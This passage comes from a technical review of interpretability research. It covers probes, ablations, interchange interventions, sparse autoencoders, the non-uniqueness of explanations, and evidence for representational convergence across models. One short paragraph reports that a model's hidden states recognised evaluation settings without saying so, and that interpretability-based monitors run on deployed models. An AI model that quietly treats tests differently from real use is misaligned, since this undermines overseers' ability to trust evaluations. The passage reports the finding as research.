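These conditions do not establish whether the network uses the model. Li and colleagues call a world model *causal* if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the way the model predicts, and *causally complete* if it determines the whole output. The edits to Othello-GPT, which changed the hidden state at the last position in several layers, are evidence of a causal model. Editing only one layer also worked, but less well, probably because later layers could still use unedited information from earlier positions. Later studies found that Othello-GPT also relies on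 brittle rules of thumb, so its model of the board explains only part of its behaviour.

Li and colleagues do not infer a world model from perfect accuracy, because a program could predict every board in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. The table would need a separate entry for each of the game's 549,946 possible sequences, counting the empty one, although these lead to only 5,478 different boards. Nothing in the program would connect two sequences that lead to the same board. Such a table can still satisfy the theorems about agents, which require only that someone could compute a world model from the agent's policy. Li and colleagues note that debates about world models are usually about how a system works and whether its performance will carry over to new situations, neither of which can be determined from accuracy on familiar inputs.

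### Removing parts

To learn whether a network uses a part, researchers usually ablate it, replacing its output and measuring the effect. A large effect shows that this network depends on the part for the inputs tested, but its size also depends on the replacement. Suppose a part outputs 5 for every input, and a later unit subtracts 5. Replacing the part's output with its average, which is also 5, changes nothing, but replacing it with zero disrupts later computation and makes the part look vital, even though it carries no information about the input.

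A small effect from removing a part is harder to interpret, because another part may have taken over. In the task with two names, backup heads did this when researchers removed the heads that normally copy the right name. If either of two parts is enough to produce the right answer, the model gives a wrong answer only when both are removed. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. A model with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. The name task involves three main heads and eight backups, and there are more than nine quadrillion sets of eleven.

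Strong interventions can also hide causes. Suppose a network answers "yes" if u + v is above zero, where u and v are each between −1 and 1. Adding 10 to u makes the answer "yes" whatever v is. A researcher who made only this change might conclude that u alone controls the answer. Lampinen and colleagues warn about such cases and add that researchers tend to use variance-based methods to choose which features to intervene on. An experiment can then confirm that a prominent feature matters while nobody tests the less prominent ones.

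### Matching a network to an algorithm

A more ambitious intervention tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose a network sees two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One possible algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. For "fig, fig" and "pear, plum", the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no".

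The researcher then replaces the part of the hidden state that seems to store the result for the left pair with the corresponding part from an input whose left pair doesn't match. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps that produce the predicted outcome. Because a result may be spread over many neurons, researchers usually train a reversible map that gathers it into a few numbers, swap those numbers, and then map back to the hidden state. The standard method allows only linear maps, essentially rotations of the hidden state.

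Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function and four other conditions hold, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as the set of all texts is. Different inputs must have different hidden states at every layer, which is almost surely true of language models in exact arithmetic. For each possible output, every layer must have some hidden state that leads to it. The network must also be large enough to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

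The map in the proof is like a codebook that lists, for each hidden state an input produces, the algorithm's intermediate result and a number identifying the input. A swap combines the intermediate result from one input with the identifying number of another, and often no real input has that combination. The codebook can therefore assign the combination to any unused hidden state, including one from which the later layers produce the answer the algorithm predicts. Every swap then succeeds, whether or not the network computes the intermediate result.

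This also happens in practice, even in networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues applied non-linear maps to language models with random weights, using the task with two names and a candidate algorithm that checked the order of the names. At every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, the swaps had the predicted outcome 100 per cent of the time. Those models couldn't have been running the algorithm, so the map must have supplied it.

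The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it or that it will work on new inputs. The maps failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences. On the task with pairs, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that starts by copying the first object. Even the non-linear map matched the algorithm's predictions only about half the time, probably because the map was too small.

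The simplest reply is to allow only linear maps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the largest language model's performance as it trained, while an eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start of training. The linear results therefore seem to reflect the model more closely. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but can't justify it formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

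A researcher who allows only linear maps can't tell whether a result has disappeared or merely changed format. In a small network trained on the task with pairs, linear maps suggested that the intermediate results had largely faded by the third layer, but non-linear maps found them in every layer. Success with linear maps also isn't evidence that networks generally store information linearly, because the method assumes that they do. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case whether to restrict the map. Requiring a map to work on unfamiliar inputs seems at least as important as requiring it to be linear, because there is no reason to expect a codebook made for one set of names to work for another.

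### Many explanations of one network

Linear maps don't guarantee a unique explanation either. *Paper Spotlight*, a 2025 blog post, gives the example of a network that computes XOR, meaning it outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has three hidden units and outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ is greater than ½.

| Which inputs are 1 | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
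| Left only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two students, Alice and Bob, try to explain it. Alice notices that h₁ − h₃ is 1 when only the left input is on, and h₂ − h₃ is 1 when only the right input is on, so she concludes that the output unit computes "left only OR right only". Bob notices that 1 − h₃ is 1 unless both inputs are on, and h₁ + h₂ − h₃ is 1 when at least one is on, so he concludes that the output unit computes "not both AND at least one".

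Interventions fit Alice's and Bob's interpretations equally well. Setting the hidden units to 1, 1 and 0 turns on both of Alice's signals, and the output is 1, as an OR gate requires. Setting them to 1, 0 and 1 turns off both of Bob's signals, and the output is 0, as an AND gate requires.

The post comments on *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, in which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations of a trained XOR network with two hidden layers of three units each. They first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They then listed every consistent way to label the units in each circuit as logic gates, which gave 45,543 interpretations in total. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match them to hidden states with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

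Larger networks allowed more explanations. When each hidden layer grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches with an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced these numbers, but going beyond four functions brought no noticeable further reduction. Enumerating every explanation is impossible in large networks, but the last few layers alone of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

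Some of these explanations may differ only slightly, for example in whether they include a connection that hardly matters. Méloux and colleagues nevertheless regard most of them as incompatible, because they involve different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Nobody knows how far the counts would carry over to language models trained on varied data. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale but argue that anyone who expects this needs to show why.

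One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. That seems reasonable for many engineering purposes, but it is less satisfying when we want to know which algorithm the network uses, since the rival explanations may all predict the same behaviour.

Another reply is to set a stricter standard for explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest applying causal abstraction, the theory behind the swapping experiments, more strictly. An explanation would have to account for all the network's states, and leaving out any part would require a causal justification. This could eliminate many of the 85 circuits, because they disagree about which parts the intact network needs. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work well, because many are equally simple, and one extra unit is a weak reason to reject a completely different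 algorithm.

Alice and Bob agree about every weight and every hidden value, so no further experiment on the network would settle their dispute. It resembles the dispute about whether the governor's arms represent speed. Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the same motions with different quantities, and physicists use both.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss accepting explanations at several levels, an approach that Martina Vilas and colleagues borrowed from cognitive neuroscience. "It computes XOR", "it combines three detectors" and a full list of weights can all be true of the same network. Under this approach, researchers trust an explanation more if it passes several kinds of test and fits with what they know at other levels. The approach deals with apparent conflicts between levels, but two algorithms proposed at the same level can still conflict.

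### Dictionaries of directions

Probes and swaps require a researcher to say in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It learns a large dictionary of directions dᵢ and rebuilds each hidden state as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant and each strength fᵢ is zero or positive. A common version trains the autoencoder to minimise the error plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, so that most of them are zero for any one input. Other versions simply keep the few largest. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each direction and give it a label, such as "mentions a cat".

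A good result shows that a few directions at a time are enough to rebuild the hidden states fairly accurately, but not that the network computes with those directions. Suppose a network stores "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so a red square is (1, 1). A dictionary with one unit-length direction for each feature needs strengths of 1 and 1, for a total of 2. With an added unit-length direction along (1, 1), it can rebuild the same state with a single strength of √2, or about 1.4. The penalty on total strength therefore favours a separate entry for red squares, even though the network stores colour and shape independently.

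The dictionary also depends on the autoencoder's random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in these weights. With a dictionary of about 131,000 directions for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared between runs. Autoencoders trained with the penalty on the sum of strengths agreed more than those that kept only the largest strengths. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's hidden states, not a complete list of the features it uses.

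In an even harder test, Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders produced similarly interpretable features for trained transformers and transformers with random weights. A random transformer still carries information about which words are in its input, so a direction that responds to one word or a group of related words can be easy to label. By the standard Li and colleagues set for learned world models, such a feature could come entirely from the data.

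*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) places the result in a wider pattern, noting that probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of random networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because they deliberately left out a correction for testing many places at once, the standard analysis of the time found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Testing 50,000 places with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm at each would produce about 50 false alarms on average. The paper recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives.

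An interpretable label isn't enough to show that a sparse autoencoder feature reflects something the model learned. The evidence is stronger if the feature reappears across autoencoder runs and has no counterpart in a random network. Testing whether the model uses the feature requires an intervention. Even a feature that passes all these tests doesn't show that the dictionary is complete.

### How complete an account researchers expect

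In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can understand most neurons directly, without dictionaries, even in models with trillions of parameters. Early researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and many blamed superposition, in which a network packs unrelated features into the same neurons. Cammarata reports that after architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If this is right, much of the difficulty came from the architecture rather than the task. But judgements that a neuron is easy to interpret need to be checked against random networks, just as labels for dictionary features do.

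*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer networks fully to working on problems that bear directly on the safe development of advanced AI. Anthropic's team has made a similar change, partly because new tools can describe hidden states in ordinary language.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn a hidden state into a written description and another to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewarded accurate rebuilding, not descriptions that people would find true or clear, so the descriptions could in principle have become a misleading code. They nevertheless became more informative during training, and they helped reveal cases in which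 Claude Opus 4.6's hidden states represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked those cases with independent methods.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the Anthropic team's main aim used to be to fully understand a model's mechanisms by breaking the model into interpretable components and describing how they interact. Lindsey reports that this has proved difficult, while translating hidden states into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on these translation tools on models in use, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months and on research that describes a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction.

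## Comparisons of large models trained separately

An explanation of one language model may not apply to another. If researchers find the same structure in many models trained separately, they can't conclude from this alone that every capable model needs it. The models may have learned from the same web pages or have similar designs, or the structure may just be the easiest one to learn.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

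Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when they learn from different kinds of data. They compared images and text to the shadows of real objects, which are all that the prisoners in Plato's cave can see.

Two networks' hidden states have no common axes, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network places close together. They gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The score for two models is the share of neighbours they have in common, averaged over all items. If a photograph of a lighthouse and its caption have two of their ten neighbours in common, that item scores 0.2.

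Better language models agreed more closely with the vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, where chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. They also compared 78 vision models with each other and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations.

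"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes for the similarity between the representations of separately trained models. Each extra task rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a model that handles many tasks. Larger models are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Training also tends to produce simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger networks. Only the first cause would make the shared structure a requirement of the tasks, since the other two concern which solutions training can reach and which it tends to produce.

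Huh and colleagues also give a derivation for an idealised world, in which every event has exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either. A network learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data and mild assumptions, the inner product of its hidden states for observations a and b becomes, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

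This quantity, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If pictures and captions both match events one for one, the probabilities are the same for both, so the inner products must be too. Real captions don't meet this condition, because many different captions fit the same photograph and a photograph can't express some ideas, such as a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues accept that such differences limit agreement, and they found that longer captions raised the scores.

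### How much agreement is left

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores are high even for unrelated networks. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score, compares two networks' whole tables of similarities between inputs. Two sets of 1,024 hidden states filled with independent random numbers score about 0.5 if each state has 1,024 numbers, and about 0.8 if each has 4,096. The scores are high because, in wide random states, every input is far more similar to itself than to any other, and the two tables match in that respect.

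Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Suppose two unrelated layers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a high score, and the comparisons are independent. Two 12-layer models then give 144 comparisons and about a 13 per cent chance of at least one high score, while two 40-layer models give 1,600 comparisons and about an 80 per cent chance.

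Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which picture and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They set the zero point at a score that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceeded. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement. The 204 pairs are weaker evidence than 204 independent pairs would be, because they combine 17 vision models with 12 language models from only three families.

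In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once, because the nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore built a global score that ignores exact distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length, and measures the proportion of links that two models' trees share. The score was above chance for all 204 pairs, generally rose with model size, and closely tracked the nearest-neighbour score (a rank correlation of 0.968).

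Part of that correlation comes from the method itself, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and such links make up at least half the tree. The other half of You and colleagues' argument is more persuasive. When they also required the distances to match, the local and global scores fell together, to about 6 per cent of their original values at one strict setting. A large fall was inevitable at that setting, where even a 1 per cent mismatch in a distance reduces a link's weight by nearly two-thirds. But the advantage of larger models also shrank, which suggests that scale doesn't bring models closer to the same distances.

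The nearest-neighbour score is also coarse when it uses ten neighbours out of only 1,024 items. If a collection contains only one lighthouse, both models might place it nearest to a boat. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the same test items but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million others. For one vision model and one language model, the score fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop. Agreement between vision and language stayed stable when the comparison used the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of the nearest ten.

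Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. This seems mostly right, but some of the detail is shared. The value of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level, and within single categories of the image collection ImageNet, vision and language models agreed 77 to 85 per cent as much as vision models agreed with each other.

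Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the original trend continued in newer language models. Agreement with vision models levelled off as ability on reasoning benchmarks increased, but partly continued to rise when ability was measured by tasks closer to predicting text. Adding several captions for each picture also lowered the agreement scores, though they treat this as a flaw in the measure rather than as evidence that the models differ.

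### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

In 2024 the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed that, for networks of a fixed size, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions are likely to be more alike. They call this the contravariance principle. The first cause that Huh and colleagues give is a version of this idea.

The network with nine inputs partly supports this. When it only had to add a and b modulo 3, its hidden state could partition the inputs in 125 ways. If it must also report a from the same hidden state, it has to keep all nine inputs apart, so only one partition remains. But the two tasks don't determine the geometry, so two solutions can still differ in the distances between inputs and in which inputs are neighbours.

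Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a formal version in *Contravariance Theory* that constrains geometry. Nayebi's earlier theorem showed only that successful agents with minimal memories agree up to some recoding. The new theorems cover two networks of similar layered design. If a linear map (plus a constant) takes network A's hidden states to network B's at two successive layers, then each unit in A whose non-linear step affects the next layer must match a single unit in B, up to scale.

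The proof relies on the bend in a standard unit's output, which is zero until its input becomes positive. If B's units were mixtures of A's, their bends would be in different places, and no linear map between the next layers could move the bends back to where A's are. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of active units that any network of the same design needs in that layer. If the layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80 active ones, at least 80 of A's units have a match in B.

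A second theorem shows that if minimal networks on hard enough tasks have linearly related final layers, their earlier layers must be linearly related too. Two language models that produce identical probabilities have linearly related last hidden states, so in principle identical behaviour could force the models to agree unit by unit.

Yamins and Nayebi infer that "convergent evolution is probably inevitable" between artificial networks and brains, which goes well beyond what anyone can currently check. Nobody knows how many units a network needs to predict English, and the backup heads in language models suggest that real networks have more parts than they need. The principle also can't explain why larger models agree more, since size alone doesn't remove solutions. Harder tasks or inductive bias would have to account for that trend.

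### Telling the explanations apart

Once chance is accounted for, at least four explanations of agreement remain, and several could be true together.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The models learned from similar data | Agreement falls when one model learns from different data, or from data with one regularity removed |
| The models have similar architectures | Different designs agree less after training on identical data, or similar designs agree before any training |
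| Easy features dominate the score | Agreement largely disappears after researchers remove the most prominent features |
| Few good solutions exist | Deliberate attempts to train an equally good model with different hidden states fail |

Koepke and colleagues provide some evidence for the third explanation. They compared vision and language models using only the few patterns that account for most of the variation in each. Agreement peaked at 0.75 with the top three patterns and fell to 0.55 as they added the rest. The remaining patterns still matched between models of the same kind, so they weren't noise. In the experiment with easy and hard features, similarity scores likewise reflected mainly the easy ones.

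Only the fourth explanation implies that capable models must have the shared structure. Testing it would require trying to build a capable model unlike the others, which nobody in these comparisons did. Huh and colleagues mention that researchers' preferences and the available hardware may push designs in the same direction. Other researchers who deliberately looked for unusual solutions in small networks found hidden states shaped like elephants.

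Even real agreement between models wouldn't show that they converge on reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations from different kinds of data align, but calls the Platonic reading unmotivated. It points out that the events underlying the data aren't a representation, so representations can't converge to them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that correlations between hidden states can't settle what those states represent. For example, a state activated by both horses and distant cows might represent "horse" or "horse or distant cow", and a matching state in a second network would correlate with it perfectly in either case.

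### Why months form a circle

Isolating a cause is hard when comparing whole models, but easier for a specific structure that researchers can derive from the data. In many language models, the hidden states for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle to how often pairs of words occur near each other.

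Their proof concerns word-embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed list of numbers and learn only from pairs of nearby words. Earlier work had shown that these lists capture the strongest patterns in a table with an entry for every pair of words,

M = (P(a, b) − P(a)P(b)) / ½(P(a, b) + P(a)P(b)),

which is approximately the pointwise mutual information. If the lists are long enough, and the table has no negative eigenvalues, their inner products reproduce the table exactly. (An appendix relaxes the condition on eigenvalues.)

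The main premise is a symmetry in which the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so January and February have the same entry as November and December. An example with four seasons is enough to show what follows from this symmetry.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
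| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table, the patterns it only rescales, are always waves. Multiplying the table by (1, 0, −1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, −1) gives 0.8 times the same pattern. Using these two patterns as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), in order around a circle. The table rescales the pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) by only 0.4. This pattern adds a smaller third coordinate that alternates up and down, which bends the circle into a saddle shape. The last pattern, (1, 1, 1, 1), is the same for every season, so subtracting the average removes it.

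Symmetry guarantees waves, but the circle is the strongest pattern only if the entries fall off suitably with distance. If the entries were 0.6 for opposite seasons and 0.2 for neighbouring ones, the alternating pattern would be the strongest, and winter would lie close to summer. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential fall describes real text well, and the resulting formulas matched the arrangement of months in word embeddings and large language models. They also derived an open curve with ripples for historical years, which don't wrap round, and this matched too.

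Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured how well the symmetry holds. In a Wikipedia corpus of 17 million words, replacing the entry for each pair of months with the average for all pairs the same distance apart accounted for 87 per cent of the variance. The months' embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the predicted positions, against 0.35 with shuffled labels.

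Storan and colleagues also extended the proof to other symmetries. In 371 Bach chorales, shifting every chord by the same interval, or exchanging major and minor chords in a mirror image, changes the statistics of chord pairs only moderately. The theory then predicts interleaved circles of major and minor chords, and embeddings trained on the chorales matched them with a cosine similarity of 0.98. A transformer trained on chords reached 0.91, but this is weaker evidence because they calculated the prediction from the transformer's own similarities instead of the music. For stars and planets, where the symmetry is rotation of the sky, they found the predicted patterns in five of seven language models.

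The months still form a circle when the premise about them fails. Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics of Wikipedia, and embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word still put the months in order on a circle. They left out May, which is also a verb. Other words supply the missing information, since "ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" near "August". They prove that if time of year affects enough words, deleting a few entries hardly changes the strongest patterns in the whole co-occurrence table. The limited width of the embeddings helps, because an embedding wide enough to reproduce the whole table would also reproduce the deletions.

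### Numbers and their remainders

Language models also represent numbers with periodic features. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) broke the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 into waves. Every model they examined, including transformers, recurrent networks and older word embeddings, had strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Counts of how often each number appears in the training text had the same strong waves, probably because people favour round numbers. The waves are therefore no evidence that a model has learned arithmetic.

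A stricter test is whether a linear probe can recover a number's last digit, which is its remainder after division by 10. Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. On their scoring scale, 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect.

| Source of the embeddings | Waves with period 10? | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 85 |
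| Gated DeltaNet (a newer recurrent design) | Yes | 78 |
| Mamba-2 (a newer recurrent design) | Yes | 77 |
| word2vec | Yes | 29 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent design) | Yes | Near 0 |
| Counts of each number | Yes | Near 0 |

Fu and colleagues prove that the waves are necessary for reading the remainder but not sufficient. Without waves at period 10 or its harmonics, the numbers ending in each digit have the same average embedding, so logistic regression, the standard linear probe, learns nothing useful. (A threshold chosen in some other way might beat guessing slightly, but couldn't separate the digits perfectly.)

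To see why waves aren't sufficient, suppose the embedding is a single number, the last digit plus B times the number of tens. If B is 0.001, then 7, 17 and 27 lie at 7, 7.001 and 7.002, close together and far from numbers with other last digits. If B is 3, they lie at 7, 10 and 13, and 14 also lies at 7. The averages for consecutive last digits are still one unit apart, so the waves are exactly as strong, but the groups overlap. The LSTM in the experiment had a stronger wave of period 10 than the transformer.

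To find out what makes remainders readable, the researchers changed the transformer's training text. Replacing every number with a random one, drawn at the original frequencies, left the waves intact but reduced the score to chance. Moving sequences of numbers into unrelated texts lowered the score from 85 to 29. Allowing only one number per training sequence gave a score of 45, and allowing eight gave 77. The model therefore learns remainders both from the words around a number and from other numbers nearby.

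Architecture also matters. Adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, let the LSTM learn readable remainders. Changing the optimiser changed the scores by smaller amounts, and in different directions for different architectures.

Fu and colleagues found a second way for remainders to become readable when they trained transformers only on addition. When numbers of up to nine digits were split into three-digit tokens, the model had to add each pair of tokens, plus any carry, and keep the remainder after division by 1,000. Remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 became almost perfectly readable with both optimisers. When every number fitted in one token, the model never had to compute a remainder, and the features varied with the optimiser and the random start. Small networks trained on modular addition also have to compute remainders, as their task.

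The results also varied with the number base: addition in base 15 produced readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15, but addition in base 16 produced none. Fu and colleagues explain that 10 and 15 can each be split into factors that share no divisor other than 1, which divides the task into smaller independent ones, but 16 can't. This explanation fits the results but doesn't prove that the features must appear. A network adding in base 16 could still have made parity readable, since the parity of a sum depends only on the parities of the numbers added.

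### From a regularity to a conditional necessity

The derivation about months shows that word embeddings must place the months on a circle if their inner products reproduce a table with the right symmetry, and its entries fall off suitably with distance. Checking this doesn't require training many models, and researchers can measure the premises about the text. But the result depends on the statistics of the text and the embedding model's objective, so it doesn't show that a system must place months on a circle to use a calendar.

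The derivation has a gap for large language models. They learn to predict the next token, which doesn't require the inner products of their hidden states to match any table of word pairs. Even identical predictions determine the last hidden states only up to a linear map, which can stretch a circle into a long, thin ellipse. The circles in language models therefore remain an empirical finding. Karkada and colleagues point to evidence that language models learn the statistics of word pairs before more complicated ones, which would explain the match, but this is a claim about inductive bias. They also found that the circle becomes rounder through the layers when the context shows that "May" is a month, which a theory of fixed word embeddings doesn't cover.

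The derivation predicts that if the training text were rewritten so that seasonal words appeared mostly with words from the opposite half of the year, the circle should give way to a different arrangement, even with the same architecture and optimiser. That change would be hard to explain without the derivation. The results about numbers offer fewer such predictions. The frequencies in the text are enough to produce the waves, but no one has yet proved which combinations of text, architecture and optimiser must make the remainders readable.
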